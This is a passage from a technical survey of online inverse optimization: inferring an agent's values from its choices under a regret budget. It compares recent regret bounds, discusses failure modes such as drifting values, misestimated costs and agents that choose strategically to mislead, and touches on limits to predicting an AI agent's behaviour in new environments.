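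The two variable-metric results came from Google, and AI systems found the proofs. According to Cai and colleagues, an agentic system running on Gemini 3.1 Pro obtained their main result from a single initial prompt. Gupta and colleagues credit their proof to another automated system, built on Gemini 4. Researchers on both teams checked the arguments, and the October paper also has a machine-checked version in the proof language Lean.

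### Cutting at the centroid

The centroid method estimates the value vector as the centroid of the consistent vectors, so each cut removes at least 37% of their volume.

However, a small volume doesn't guarantee small losses. Suppose the remaining set in two dimensions is a rectangle 1 unit long and 0.001 units wide. Its area is tiny, but an opponent who cuts it across the long direction can still cause a loss of about 0.5. With more dimensions, an opponent can greatly reduce the volume by cutting across thin directions, where mistakes cause almost no loss, before cutting across a long one.

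The remedy is to thicken the set by a small margin in every direction, of the order of 1/T, and take the centroid of the thickened set. In outline, the argument has three steps:

1. The thickened set always contains a ball whose radius is the margin. Its volume can't fall below roughly 1/T^d of what it was at the start.
2. A cut across a direction much wider than the margin removes a fixed share of the volume. The number of such cuts is therefore at most of the order of d log T, and each loses at most a constant.
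3. A cut across a direction as thin as the margin loses only about 1/T. Even T of these add up to no more than a constant.

With 11 coordinates and 1,000 rounds, the volume can shrink by 37% about 166 times before it reaches the floor. With a million rounds, the margin has to be thinner, so the volume can shrink by 37% about 331 times. The logarithm in the bound comes from this thinning, and any method that measures progress by volume has the same problem.

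### A matrix in place of the set

Cai and colleagues keep no set of candidates. Their learner stores an estimate p and a d × d matrix H, which records how much it has learned about each direction. H starts as the identity matrix, which treats all directions alike. When a recommendation is wrong, the learner takes v, the direction from the recommended action to the agent's action, scaled to length 1, and does the following:

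1. It computes s = √(vᵀH⁻¹v). This number is 1 for a completely new direction and smaller for one it has already explored.
2. It adds (τ/s)vvᵀ to H, which marks v as better explored.
3. It moves the estimate by αH⁻¹v, using the new H. The step is long in new directions and short in explored ones.

The constants are τ = 1/(6d) and α = R/(2√3 d), where R is the greatest possible distance from the starting estimate to the hidden vector.

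We can run this on the three ad positions, using their guessed values as the estimate. The starting estimate of 0.50 for each position is at most √3/2 from any possible value vector, so α is 1/12 and τ is 1/18. After the wrong prediction in the earlier example, the estimate for the middle position rises to 0.556 and the estimate for the bottom falls to 0.444. At the same prices, the middle now has an estimated utility of 0.456 and the bottom 0.394, so the observer next predicts the middle. The observer has not ruled out any value vectors, and the estimates move back if later choices point the other way.

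To bound the total loss, Cai and colleagues track D, the distance from the estimate to the hidden vector, measured with H so that explored directions count for more. A wrong recommendation has two opposite effects. The step brings the estimate closer to the hidden vector, but the change to H makes the remaining distance count for more. If r is the loss in the game, the two effects together give

new D² ≤ old D² − αr + α²s².

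Since D² starts at no more than R² and can't become negative, adding this up over all rounds gives

α × (total loss) ≤ R² + α² × (sum of all s²).

It remains to show that the sum of the s² is finite. The matrix H stretches space along d perpendicular directions, by factors h_1, ..., h_d that all start at 1. The sum of 1/√h_i over these directions is the trace of H^(−1/2). This trace starts at d, never rises and never falls below zero. Cai and colleagues prove that each wrong recommendation lowers it by at least τs²/4. The s² therefore sum to at most 4d/τ, or 24d², however long the game lasts. With the chosen α, the second term on the right is at most 2R², and the total loss is at most 3R²/α = 6√3 dR, or about 10.4dR.

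Dividing by s in the second step removes the logarithm. In one dimension, H is a single number h, and s² is 1/h. If the learner just added τ each time, h would grow in proportion to the number of mistakes n, so the s² values would shrink like 1/n and their sum would grow like log n. Dividing by s makes √h grow in proportion to n instead, so the s² values shrink like 1/n² and their sum stays finite. The analysis also needs the new trace measure. Earlier analyses measured volume with the logarithm of H's determinant, which has no upper limit.

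### Taking updates back

This method is still inefficient because it never undoes a change to H. Each change permanently increases the measured distance to the hidden vector, so the learner has to make small changes and take small steps. Gupta and colleagues make each change temporary. They tie it to a slab, a narrow band around the estimate's position when the change is made, and the learner cancels the change as soon as the estimate leaves the slab.

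The cancellation removes most of what the change added to the measured distance, so the learner can make much heavier changes and take longer steps. For k arms with all guesses starting at 0.50, the first mistake moves two of the guesses by 0.12 each, whatever k is. In the September method, they move by 0.056 with three arms and 0.010 with a hundred. The heavier changes would be harmful if they were permanent. Gupta and colleagues give an example with ten or more dimensions in which the opponent always returns the same direction. Without cancellation, the steps would shrink so fast that the estimate would never reach its target, and the learner would lose a fixed amount every round.

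### A bound proportional to the number of arms

The October result can be converted to arms by rescaling. (This conversion and the other figures for arms in the rest of this section are original calculations from the published theorems.) First, subtract the lowest cost in the round from all the costs, which doesn't change any comparison. An arm that still costs more than 1 can't be the best, so the observer can leave it out. The actions (e_i, −c_i), where e_i stands for the 1 in position i, then have length at most √2, and the weights (v, 1) have length at most √(k + 1). Scaling both to length 1 divides every utility by √(2(k + 1)). In k + 1 dimensions the regret is below 13√(k + 1), so in the original units it is below

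13√2 × (k + 1), or about 18.4(k + 1).

This treats the weight on cost as unknown, although the observer knows that it is 1. Playing the cutting game directly on the k guessed values avoids this. The guesses start at 0.50, so the hidden vector is at most √k/2 away. Gupta and colleagues bound the game's total loss by (51/8) × R√d, which is about 3.19k here, with R = √k/2 and d = k. The regret of each prediction is at most √2 times the loss in the game, so the total prediction regret is at most about 4.51k.

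Together with the k/4 lower bound, this settles the open question of Alaei and colleagues for an agent that never errs. The smallest regret that any predictor can guarantee grows in proportion to the number of arms, and only the constant is still unknown. Dewasurendra's vote was enough to establish this two months earlier. His theorem gives a bound of 4k + 4 if the observer covers the cube of possible value vectors with a grid, but the grid is far too large to use with many arms.

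| Number of arms | Volume vote | Cai and colleagues | Dewasurendra | Gupta and colleagues | No algorithm can guarantee less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 21 | 12 | 9 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 18,000 | 232 | 44 | 45 | 2.5 |
| 50 | 12,250,000 | 2,598 | 204 | 225 | 12.5 |

These guarantees cover the worst possible costs and values, so they don't show how the methods would rank on an ordinary record. The volume vote's true worst case may be far below its guarantee. But the variable-metric method of Cai and colleagues also needs much less computation. For ten arms, it takes a few hundred operations per round, while sampling the consistent set afresh takes billions.

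### Agents that make mistakes

The 2019 bound multiplies k⁴ log T by f(T) + 1, so each unit of the agent's regret can add thousands to the bound. The bounds for the newer algorithms mostly add the agent's regret instead of multiplying by it. Some of them limit the predictor's shortfall against the arm the agent played, and others limit its shortfall against the best arm. As in the 2019 proof, these two losses differ by the agent's regret, so adding f(T) to a bound of the first kind gives a bound on prediction regret, which can be compared with the others.

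Sakaue and colleagues limit the shortfall against the agent's actual choices. If Δ is the agent's total regret, their bound is of the order of

d log T + √(Δ × d log T).

They run about log T copies of the online Newton step side by side, at different learning rates, so the learner doesn't need to know Δ. Sakaue's perceptron has the same guarantee with a single copy. For arms, both bounds become k log T + √(f(T) × k log T). Adding f(T) gives a prediction regret of order f(T) + k log T, which drops the factor k⁴ and adds the two terms instead of multiplying them.

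The square root matters most for an agent that never stops making mistakes. If the agent loses 0.02 in every round, the 2019 bound is useless, as noted earlier. Under the newer bound, the predictor's average shortfall against the agent's choices still goes to zero, so in the long run the predictor chooses about as well as the agent, and its prediction regret is at most about 0.02 per round.

Oki and Sakaue (2026), in *Finite and Corruption-Robust Regret Bounds in Online Inverse Linear Optimization*, count the agent's mistakes rather than adding up their size. If the agent's action isn't optimal in C of the rounds, their bound is of order (C + 1) × d log d for either of the two losses. It doesn't grow with T, and the learner doesn't need to know C. The learner records which weights must be larger than which others. If these comparisons form a cycle, such as 1 above 2, 2 above 3 and 3 above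 1, the agent must have made a mistake, and the learner starts again.

This method has two drawbacks for response prediction. First, it requires sets of actions in which the agent trades whole units of one item for another, as when it picks five items out of twenty. Arms with equal costs meet this requirement, but when costs are unequal, a choice no longer shows which of two values is larger. Second, C counts every mistake equally, whatever its size. An agent with a budget of 20 can make 400 mistakes of 0.05 or 20,000 mistakes of 0.001. The total loss is the same, but C is fifty times as large in the second case.

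Cai and colleagues assume only that the agent's choice is at least as good as the recommendation by the agent's own values, not that it is the best one available. For example, when the advertiser bought the top position by mistake, its utility of 0.30 still exceeded the bottom position's 0.25. If the learner had recommended the bottom position, her purchase would still point it in the right direction. When every choice meets this condition, the learner's shortfall against the agent's actual choices has the same bound as for an agent that never errs.

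When some choices fall below the recommendation, the bound grows by six times the total amount by which they do so. For arms this amount is at most f(T), and the total prediction regret is at most about

7f(T) + 9.8k^1.5.

The learner needs a limit on the total in advance to set its step size, just as the volume vote needs the budget. This is because the finite sum of s² also limits how far the estimate can travel. Misleading choices could push the estimate so far from the hidden vector that it couldn't get back, even if every later choice was optimal.

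Revoking updates removes this limit. Gupta and colleagues state in their conclusion that their algorithm tolerates misleading choices without knowing how many there will be, and they describe the one step of the proof that changes. They don't write out the full argument. With the constants from that step, the prediction regret for arms is at most about

4f(T) + 4.51k.

For three arms and a fixed budget of 20, the new bound is about 94 over any number of rounds, while the repaired bound for the volume vote exceeds 300,000 after 1,000 rounds. For a budget of √T, the new bound drops below the trivial limit of 2 per round after 15 rounds instead of 400 million. After about 1,900 rounds, it guarantees an average error below 0.1.

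Dewasurendra gives a complete proof of a bound of the same order, and he measures the loss directly against the best action. When the agent's choice contradicts a hypothesis, his learner reduces that hypothesis's weight instead of deleting it, so one mistake by the agent can't eliminate the true hypothesis. For arms, his theorem gives a bound of about 10.3f(T) + 8.9k + 7. A finer version brings the factor on the agent's regret arbitrarily close to 1 but makes the term in k larger. No observer can in general expect less regret than the agent's fixed budget, or guarantee less than k/4, so the best possible bound for such an agent is of order f(T) + k.

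A predictor can sometimes do better than the agent it learns from. Dewasurendra tested a version of the vote on film ratings from MovieLens. For each of ten users, the true values came from a model with two hidden factors that was fitted to the ratings. Each of 256 rounds offered ten films, and the learner then saw the one that the user had rated highest, which wasn't always the best one according to the model. A choice could lose at most 1 per round. The average total loss was 14.82 for the users' own choices, 7.74 for a standard learner with a single estimate, and 3.53 for the vote. The vote lost less than the user's own choices for all ten users. However, the comparison treats the fitted model as the truth, and the test didn't check whether that model predicts ratings it wasn't fitted to.

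### Limits on the number of wrong predictions

A limit on the number of wrong predictions still requires a minimum gap between the best option and the rest. Amin and colleagues got this gap in 2015 from their grid of values. In September 2026, Kitaoka proved a finite limit without a grid on the hidden weights. As Gupta and colleagues summarize it, a version of the online Newton step makes finitely many mistakes if the coordinates of all actions are whole numbers in a fixed range, the weights are non-negative and add up to 1, and the best action is unique in every round. Its total regret is also finite, with a bound that includes a factor of d² and also depends on the range.

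Whole numbers help because a fixed range allows only finitely many different comparisons between actions, so for any given weights, the gap between the best action and the next one can't become arbitrarily small. Prices in whole cents appear to fit this condition if values are also measured in cents. But a range of 100 cents is much wider than a range of 0 to 1, so the limit could be large.

When the margin is known, Dewasurendra's theorem gives a tighter limit on the number of wrong predictions, because it limits how many losses can exceed each size. For k arms and an agent that never errs, at most (k + 1)j predictions can lose more than 2/2^j, for any whole number j of at least 1. If the best arm always leads by at least 0.05, every wrong prediction loses more than 2/64, or about 0.03, so we can set j = 6. The predictor then makes at most 24 wrong predictions with three arms and at most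 66 with ten. The limits for the volume vote are about 200 and 33,000.

If the extension that Gupta and colleagues sketch is correct, prediction and choice differ in at most about (4f(T) + 4.51k)/m rounds for an agent that errs, where m is the margin. With three arms, a budget of 20 and a margin of 0.05, the limit is about 1,870 rounds, compared with 817,000 for the volume vote.

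## What the inference assumes, and what happens when an assumption fails

The volume vote and its successors work for any true values and any sequence of costs, but they rely on several assumptions about the agent and about what the observer knows:

- Costs vary enough to show how far apart the values are.
- The agent's regret stays within the budget that the observer assumes.
- Each arm's average value stays the same over time.
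- The observer knows the costs that the agent responds to, and the agent maximizes value minus cost.
- Wrong beliefs don't distort the agent's choices for long.
- The agent doesn't choose in order to mislead the observer.

(The numerical examples in this section are original calculations unless the text names a source.)

### Costs that never change

The error bounds hold even if costs never change, because the observer then only has to learn which arm is best. But this may not be enough to predict the agent's choice once costs change. Suppose an agent that never errs has chosen arm 1 over arm 2 a thousand times at equal costs. Every choice gives the same cut, v_1 ≥ v_2, so the consistent set is half of the unit square. If arm 1's cost then rises by 0.3, arm 1 is still best for the value vectors in a triangle of area 0.7²/2 = 0.245, which is 49% of the set. The vote is therefore 49 to 51,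 and the observer can do little better than guess at random.

One wrong prediction here hardly affects the total over many rounds, but a platform deciding whether to raise a price needs the first prediction after the change to be right.

An observer who can influence prices doesn't have to wait for informative ones. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies a principal who watches agents play a game and pays them for particular actions. Paying an agent for an action affects the agent in the same way as reducing the action's cost.

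The obvious method, a binary search for the payment at which the agent switches from one action to another, fails when the agent is still learning, because earlier payments continue to influence its choices. Zhang and colleagues also measure regret against the best fixed action, so an agent that has done much better than any fixed action can then choose badly for a long time and still count as a no-regret learner.

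Their own method for a single agent is simple:

1. The principal offers a payment between 0 and 2 for each action, with an average of 1 across the actions.
2. The agent acts.
3. The principal lowers the payment for the action the agent took and adjusts the others to keep the average at 1.

The agent tends to move to the action with the highest sum of utility and payment, and the principal keeps reducing that sum. On average, the payments approach levels that offset the differences in utility and make all the actions equally attractive. For the three ad positions from the first section, the utilities are 0.30, 0.40 and 0.25, and the average payments would approach about 1.02, 0.92 and 1.07. The middle position's payment is 0.10 lower than the top one's, so the middle position must be worth 0.10 more to the advertiser after costs. As before, the overall level of utility stays unknown.

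Zhang and colleagues prove that this works by treating the interaction as a zero-sum game, in which the principal wants the agent's total reward to be as low as possible. When both sides of such a game use no-regret algorithms, their average play approaches an equilibrium. In this game, the only equilibrium payments are the ones that make all actions equally attractive. If the agent has m actions and its regret after T rounds is at most C√T, the principal learns the utilities to within ε in a number of rounds of the order of

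(m³ + C²m²)/ε².

The principal doesn't need to know which algorithm the agent uses. When there are several agents, the principal also sends them signals to hold the other agents' actions nearly constant while it learns one agent's utilities.

However, the payments average about 1 per round, as much as the best possible action could be worth. A platform that sets prices can avoid most of this expense, because only the differences between payments affect which position the advertiser buys. Instead of paying her 1.02, 0.92 and 1.07, it could give discounts of 0.02 and 0.07 on the top and bottom positions and add 0.08 to the price of the middle one. This works only if the advertiser would still choose to stay in the auction.

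### A budget that is too small or too large

Suppose arm 1 is worth 0.3 more than arm 2, and the observer wrongly assumes that the agent never errs. The agent mistakenly plays arm 1 when it costs 0.5 more, losing 0.2, and then correctly plays arm 2 when arm 1 costs 0.4 more. From the first choice, the observer infers that arm 1 is worth at least 0.5 more, which excludes the true vector, as the advertiser's mistake did in the second section. From the second, the observer infers that arm 1 is worth at most 0.4 more. No vector satisfies both conditions, so the consistent set is empty and the observer can't hold a vote.

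An observer who gets an empty set at least knows that an assumption is wrong. The observer could try to repair the inference by raising the budget until some vectors fit again. For these two choices, a budget of 0.1 admits differences from 0.4 to 0.5, as in the earlier example of contradictory choices. But the true difference of 0.3 enters the set only when the budget reaches 0.2, the agent's actual regret, and the set then covers everything from 0.3 to 0.6.

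Further choices can show that a budget is still too small. If the agent plays arm 2 when arm 1 costs 0.35 more, the set for a budget of 0.1 becomes empty too. An observer can double a fixed budget each time the set becomes empty. If the starting budget was below the agent's actual regret, the budget will never exceed twice that regret. However, the error bounds don't apply while the true vector is outside the set.

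Overestimating the budget is safer than underestimating it because the true vector stays in the set, but it makes learning slower. Suppose the agent never errs and chooses arm 1 at equal costs 100 times, while the observer allows a total regret of 20. The choices rule out only the vectors in which arm 2 is worth over 0.2 more than arm 1. These make up 32% of the square, whereas an observer who correctly assumed no mistakes would rule out 50%. The first 20 choices rule out nothing. Some of the algorithms in the previous section need no budget, although their errors still grow with the agent's actual regret.

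Even with the right regret budget, there is a limit to how precisely anyone can learn an agent's values. Zhang and colleagues show this with an agent that acts as if each of its utilities were different by at most ε. Over T rounds, this adds at most εT to its regret. If the agent otherwise uses only half of its budget of C√T, and ε is at most C/(2√T), its total regret stays within the budget. It then behaves exactly like an agent that really has those other utilities. So nobody can learn utilities to within ε in fewer than C²/(4ε²) rounds, even by paying the agent. For C = 1 and a precision of 0.01, that means at least 2,500 rounds.

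### Why some assumption about mistakes is necessary

An agent's behaviour reveals nothing about its values unless we assume something about how well it chooses. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves this by splitting an agent into a reward function, which describes what it wants, and a planner, which turns any reward function into behaviour. Every reward function is consistent with any observed behaviour, because one possible planner ignores the reward function and always produces that behaviour.

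Suppose the advertiser buys the middle position every time at the original prices of 0.50, 0.10 and 0.05. At least three explanations fit:

- She wants what the middle position brings her, and she chooses well.
- Her preferences are the exact reverse, and she chooses as badly as she can.
- She doesn't value any of the positions, and she buys the middle one regardless.

More data doesn't help, even if prices vary, because each explanation can be extended to whatever she does next.

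Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't work either. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. A program that describes a person's behaviour needs only a few extra lines to become an explanation of the third kind, and the result is probably shorter than a realistic account of the person's desires and biases. Reversing both the preferences and the planner adds almost nothing to the length, so simplicity can't distinguish the first explanation from the second. The argument isn't fully formal, because the length of a program depends on the programming language, and there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language.

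They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about the agent, which observation cannot supply. The regret budget is one such assumption. If the advertiser's preferences were reversed, each purchase of the middle position would add 0.25 to her regret. After 81 purchases her regret would exceed a budget of 20, which would rule out reversed preferences. If she valued none of the positions, each purchase would add 0.05 because she didn't buy the cheapest one, and the same budget would rule out that possibility after 401 purchases. Inverse reinforcement learning has used a similar assumption since 2006, when Ratliff and colleagues added slack variables to find rewards under which the observed behaviour has low regret.

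If no value vector fits the agent's choices within the assumed regret budget, the budget is too small. But finding vectors that fit doesn't confirm the budget, because the agent might have different values and far more regret. A person with a systematic bias, such as giving too little weight to delayed rewards, repeats the same kind of mistake, so their regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. An observer who sees only the choices may mistake the bias for a preference.

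### Values that change over time

An advertiser's values stay fixed only if the chance that a click leads to a sale and the profit on each sale stay fixed. Alaei and colleagues acknowledge that both change, but consider the assumption reasonable because the changes are slow.

Even slow change in an advertiser's values matters over a long record, because the consistent set never grows. Suppose the top position is worth 0.5 more than the middle one in December and 0.3 more in January. The advertiser buys the top in December, when it costs 0.45 more, and the middle in January, when the top costs 0.40 more. Each choice is right given that month's values, but no single value vector makes both right. If the observer assumes the advertiser makes no mistakes, the set becomes empty.

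One remedy is to test value vectors only on recent rounds. The agent's regret in any round is at least zero, so its regret over the last W rounds can't exceed its regret over the whole record. The observer must also allow for drift within those rounds. If each value changes by at most δ per round, the regret of a choice made j rounds ago can be up to 2δj larger under today's values than under the values at the time. Over the last W rounds, these increases total at most about δW².

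For a budget of 20 and δ = 0.0001, the total allowance is therefore about 20 + 0.0001W². The allowance per round is 0.21 with W = 100 rounds, mostly because the original budget is spread over few rounds, and also 0.21 with W = 2,000, mostly because of drift. It is smallest, at about 0.09, with roughly 450 rounds. Unlike the usual consistent set, a set built this way never becomes arbitrarily precise, but it can follow the agent's values as they change.

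### Costs and utilities that the observer gets wrong

Some mistakes about costs do not affect the predictions. If the middle position has a hidden cost of 0.05 in every round, perhaps because the advertiser needs staff to handle the extra enquiries, she acts as if its value were 0.05 lower. The observer learns the lower value and predicts correctly. Predictions also remain correct if she counts each dollar of cost as two. Maximizing v − 2c gives the same choices as maximizing v/2 − c, so the observer learns values half as large. In both cases, the observer must allow a range of values wide enough to include the adjusted ones.

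Errors that vary from round to round are worse. If the observer's figure for each cost can be off by 0.02 in either direction, the agent's regret in a round can appear up to 0.04 too large. The observer has to add 0.04 to the budget for every round to be sure of keeping the true vector, and more data won't remove this slack.

If an agent combines value and cost differently from how the model assumes, its choices can be inconsistent with every value vector. Suppose the advertiser maximizes value per dollar instead of value minus cost, and values the middle position at 0.50 and the bottom at 0.30. When the middle costs 0.01 and the bottom 0.005, she gets 50 units of value per dollar from the middle and 60 from the bottom, so she buys the bottom. The observer concludes that the middle is worth at most 0.005 more than the bottom. Later the middle costs 0.40 and the bottom 0.25, and the top is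 too expensive to consider. The middle now gives 1.25 per dollar and the bottom 1.20, so she buys the middle, and the observer concludes that it is worth at least 0.15 more than the bottom.

She has followed her rule perfectly, but these two purchases together imply a regret of at least 0.145 under any value vector. If the prices keep alternating, the implied regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. An observer who knew her rule could make the usual method work by replacing all values and costs with their logarithms, because the arm with the highest v/c also has the highest log v − log c.

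### What the agent believes about a new situation

An agent that is still learning may act on false beliefs about the arms. The regret budget allows for this if the agent corrects them before losing too much. But an advertiser who miscounts her sales may believe for years that the top position is worth 0.5 more than the middle, when it is worth only 0.3 more. If the top costs 0.4 more, she buys it every time and loses 0.1 each time. An observer who infers a difference of 0.5 predicts every purchase correctly, yet the prediction regret rises by 0.1 per round because it depends on the true values. Her false belief doesn't harm the observer's forecasts, but it would mislead an observer who wants to choose well on her behalf.

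Forecasts can also fail when something other than the price changes. In the 2019 model, the agent learns nothing about an arm's value from a new price, so its old beliefs still apply. But if a platform changes which users see an ad, the value of a click may change as well. The advertiser's response then depends on what she thinks the change will do, which we may not be able to infer from her earlier purchases.

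Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out how much an observer can predict in such cases. They study an AI agent that maximizes expected utility according to an internal model of the world. Their observer sees much more than the one in the advertising problem, including the outcome of each decision and the utility it brought. They also assume the agent is "grounded", meaning that its beliefs about the effects of its decisions are correct in the environment where the observer has watched it. Even with all this, the observer can't be sure what the agent will do in other environments.

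In their main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments. It knows how well each one works and how the results relate to blood pressure. Doctors then want to use the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which sets everyone's blood pressure to a level that 40% of the earlier patients had naturally. The paper gives two world models that match all the earlier data equally well:

| | Treatment 0 succeeds | Treatment 1 succeeds |
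|---|---|---|
| Earlier patients, both models | 40% | 60% |
| With the second drug, first model | 20% | 80% |
| With the second drug, second model | 80% | 40% |

The AI would choose treatment 1 under the first model and treatment 0 under the second. The models differ on the 60% of patients who never had that blood pressure without the drug, and the earlier data can't show how those patients would respond.

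The observer can still limit the possibilities by assuming the worst about those patients for one treatment and the best for the other. In the example, 40% of all patients had the relevant blood pressure and did well on treatment 1, and 20% had it and did well on treatment 0. If the remaining 60% all fail on treatment 1 and succeed on treatment 0, the success rates are 40% for treatment 1 and 80% for treatment 0, so the AI might believe that treatment 1 is worse by as much as 0.4. Under the opposite assumption, it might believe that treatment 1 is better by as much as 0.8, so the observer can't rule out either choice.

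Bellot and colleagues prove that these limits are exact. An observer can rule out a decision if another decision is better even under the assumptions least favourable to that other decision. Otherwise, some model that fits the data makes the first decision better. Prediction is therefore easiest when the new situation was common in the old data. Suppose 90% of the earlier patients had the blood pressure that the drug produces, and that 80% of all patients had it and did well on treatment 1, while 30% had it and did well on treatment 0. Even if the other 10% all fail on treatment 1 and succeed on treatment 0, treatment 1 has a success rate of 80% and treatment 0 has one of 40%. Watching the agent in several environments can also narrow the range.

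If the agent knows that some part of its environment has changed, but the observer has no information about how, the observer can't rule out any decision. Weakening the assumptions about the agent can have a milder effect. Suppose the agent's beliefs about the original environment can be wrong by up to 0.1 on a standard measure of the distance between probability distributions. In the medical example, the agent might then believe that treatment 1 is worse by up to 0.55 instead of 0.4. The limit is 0.64 if the agent pursues its own idea of health, which agrees with measured success at least 90% of the time when a treatment succeeds. If the observer knows nothing about how the agent's idea of health relates to measured success, the limit is 1, and the data is useless.

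### Agents that reveal more while they learn

Under the regret budget, an agent's early experiments count as possible mistakes, which weakens the evidence. If the observer knows how the agent learns, those experiments become informative. In *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2022) call the task of inferring rewards from a learner's choices the inverse bandit problem. In their setup, each arm (option) has a fixed average reward and no cost. By watching the agent while it is still learning, an observer can infer how much worse the other arms are, as well as which arm is best. Once the agent has settled, its choices would reveal only the best arm.

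The successive arm elimination algorithm tries all the arms in turn and drops an arm when its average reward falls too far behind the leader's. The required gap shrinks as the algorithm gathers more data, so the time at which it drops an arm reveals roughly how bad that arm is. An observer can calculate the gap from the algorithm without seeing any rewards. In a standard version with a horizon of 10,000 rounds, the gap is about 0.61 after 200 trials of each arm and 0.19 after 2,000. If the learner drops an arm after 2,000 trials, that arm's reward is probably about 0.19 below the best.

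Guo and colleagues prove that the error of this estimate shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the expected number of times the learner tries the arm. Apart from a logarithmic factor, this rate matches that of averaging the rewards themselves, and no estimator can do much better. Learners that explore more have higher regret, but their choices reveal more about the rewards. In a test based on battery-charging data, the arms were 20 charging methods and the reward was battery life. Longer sequences of choices gave better estimates of battery life under each method.

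This method requires knowledge of the learner's algorithm, which Alaei and colleagues don't require. Some low-regret learners reveal nothing about the size of the gaps. For example, a learner might try arms at random for a fixed number of rounds and then always play the one with the highest average, so its trial period is the same length whether the other arms are slightly worse or much worse. Guo and colleagues show that even for learners that do react to the gaps, a simple formula based only on the number of trials isn't reliable without the details of the algorithm. If the observer knows the algorithm but not its exact settings, they can still estimate the relative size of the gaps, for example that one arm is twice as far behind the best arm as another.

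Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, try to recover what the learner currently believes about the rewards, instead of the true rewards. This is arguably the better target for predicting a learner's next choice, because the learner acts on its beliefs. They consider learners that choose at random, with higher probabilities for arms that have a high estimated reward or an uncertain one. In one version, the probability of choosing arm a is

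q_a = Φ((μ_a − κ)/σ_a),

where μ_a is the learner's estimate, σ_a is its uncertainty, and Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The number κ makes the probabilities add up to 1. An observer who knows q_a can reverse the formula to get μ_a up to the constant κ, which cancels when the observer compares two arms. The observer can calculate σ_a from the number of times the learner has tried the arm, given the learner's initial uncertainty and the amount of noise in the rewards.

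Suppose the learner has tried one arm 24 times and another 8 times, and its initial uncertainty and the noise both have a variance of 1. The uncertainties are now 0.20 and 0.33. If the learner chooses the first arm with a probability of 70%, it must believe that this arm is better by about 0.28. Mistaking 70% for 70.9% would change this inferred difference by only 0.01, but mistaking 99% for 99.9% would change it from 1.24 to 1.65. Because a tiny error in the estimated probability can have a large effect on the inferred difference once the learner almost always chooses the same arm, Petriconi and colleagues use only rounds in which both arms still have a reasonable chance of being chosen.

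The observer also has to estimate these probabilities from single choices. This is easiest if the learner updates its beliefs only between batches, because its probabilities then stay constant within each batch. Larger batches give better estimates but make the learner slower to adapt. Petriconi and colleagues simulated batches of 500 to 2,000 rounds, so the observer needs a lot of data from an agent whose beliefs are still changing.

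### Agents that choose in order to mislead

An advertiser who knows that the platform uses her past choices to set prices may want to appear to value an ad less than she does. Suppose a position is worth 0.6 to her and costs 0.5, and her only other option is not to buy, which costs nothing and is worth nothing. She refuses to buy 200 times and gives up 0.1 each time, for a total regret of 20. If the budget is 20, her record fits any value from 0 to 0.6. Five sixths of that range lies below the price, so the vote predicts that she won't buy at 0.5. If the platform then lowers the price to 0.3, she saves 0.2 per purchase and recovers the 20 in 100 rounds.

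None of this contradicts the 2019 theorem, which doesn't depend on why the agent gives up utility. But the theorem bounds only the predictor's regret, not the revenue the platform loses by setting prices too low. An advertiser who expects large savings may also be willing to exceed the budget.

Game theorists have studied this behaviour in Stackelberg games, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds. Here the leader is the platform that sets the auction rules, and the follower is the advertiser. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) describes a follower who consistently acts as if he had different preferences.

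In their example, a defender patrols one of two conservation areas, and a poacher attacks one. Type A poachers gain 3 from an unguarded area 1 and 1/3 from an unguarded area 2. Type B poachers gain 1 from either. Both types lose 1 if the defender is patrolling the area they attack. The defender's best strategy against type A is to patrol area 1 three quarters of the time. The poacher then breaks even, and the defender gains 0.5 on average. Against type B, the best strategy is to patrol each area half the time, which gives the defender 0. If a type A poacher imitates type B, the defender switches to the even patrol, the poacher gains 1 on average by attacking area 1, and the defender gets 0 instead of 0.5.

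The defender can prevent this by removing the incentive to imitate type B. When the poacher seems to be type B, the defender patrols area 1 just over half the time, so that a real type B poacher would attack area 2. To keep imitating type B, a type A poacher must then attack area 2 as well, where he loses on average, so he does better by acting on his real preferences. If both types are equally common, the defender gains about 0.25 on average, compared with nothing if the imitation succeeds.

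Designing such a strategy is much harder in general. Gan and colleagues prove that even finding a reasonable approximation is computationally intractable, assuming P ≠ NP, a standard conjecture in computer science. The problem is tractable in a version where the leader chooses at random among strategies for each apparent type and makes honesty the follower's best option. In some games, taking deception into account could improve the leader's payoff by an arbitrarily large factor. Deception can also help the leader. In a version of the prisoner's dilemma, the follower pretends to prefer mutual cooperation, which reassures the leader enough to cooperate, and both end up better off.

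Gan and colleagues let the follower imitate only types from a fixed list. Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020) remove this restriction in *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games*. They show that for various ways a leader might learn from a follower, the follower can always compute false preferences that are optimal or nearly optimal for him. So the follower can still plan a deception when there are infinitely many possible value vectors.

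The payment method of Zhang and colleagues offers some protection against an agent that tries to mislead the principal. Its guarantee holds for any agent whose regret stays within the limit, so a deceptive agent can distort the estimates only as far as that limit allows. The method doesn't help if the agent will accept much higher losses now for a better price later.

Another defence is to react slowly to what the follower does. Haghtalab and colleagues developed this approach in 2022 for followers who plan ahead. Suppose the advertiser values each gain 1% less for every round she has to wait. A permanent saving of 0.2 per round is then worth about 20 to her if it starts immediately, but only about 0.13 if it starts 500 rounds later. That is less than she would lose by twice refusing to buy, so a delay of this length removes most of the incentive to deceive. The delay also means the platform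 takes 500 rounds to respond when an advertiser's values really change.

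## Tests on bidders, advertisers and language models

The studies in this section, most of which involve advertisers, test methods closely related to the volume vote. These methods also infer what an agent wants by assuming that its regret is low. None of the studies runs the volume vote itself on real choices, and Alaei and colleagues report no experiment. The nearest test is the one on film ratings described earlier, which used Dewasurendra's vote.

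The advertising studies measure regret against the best fixed bid, while the 2019 model measures it round by round, so the same behaviour would show at least as much regret under the 2019 definition.

### How much regret bidders have

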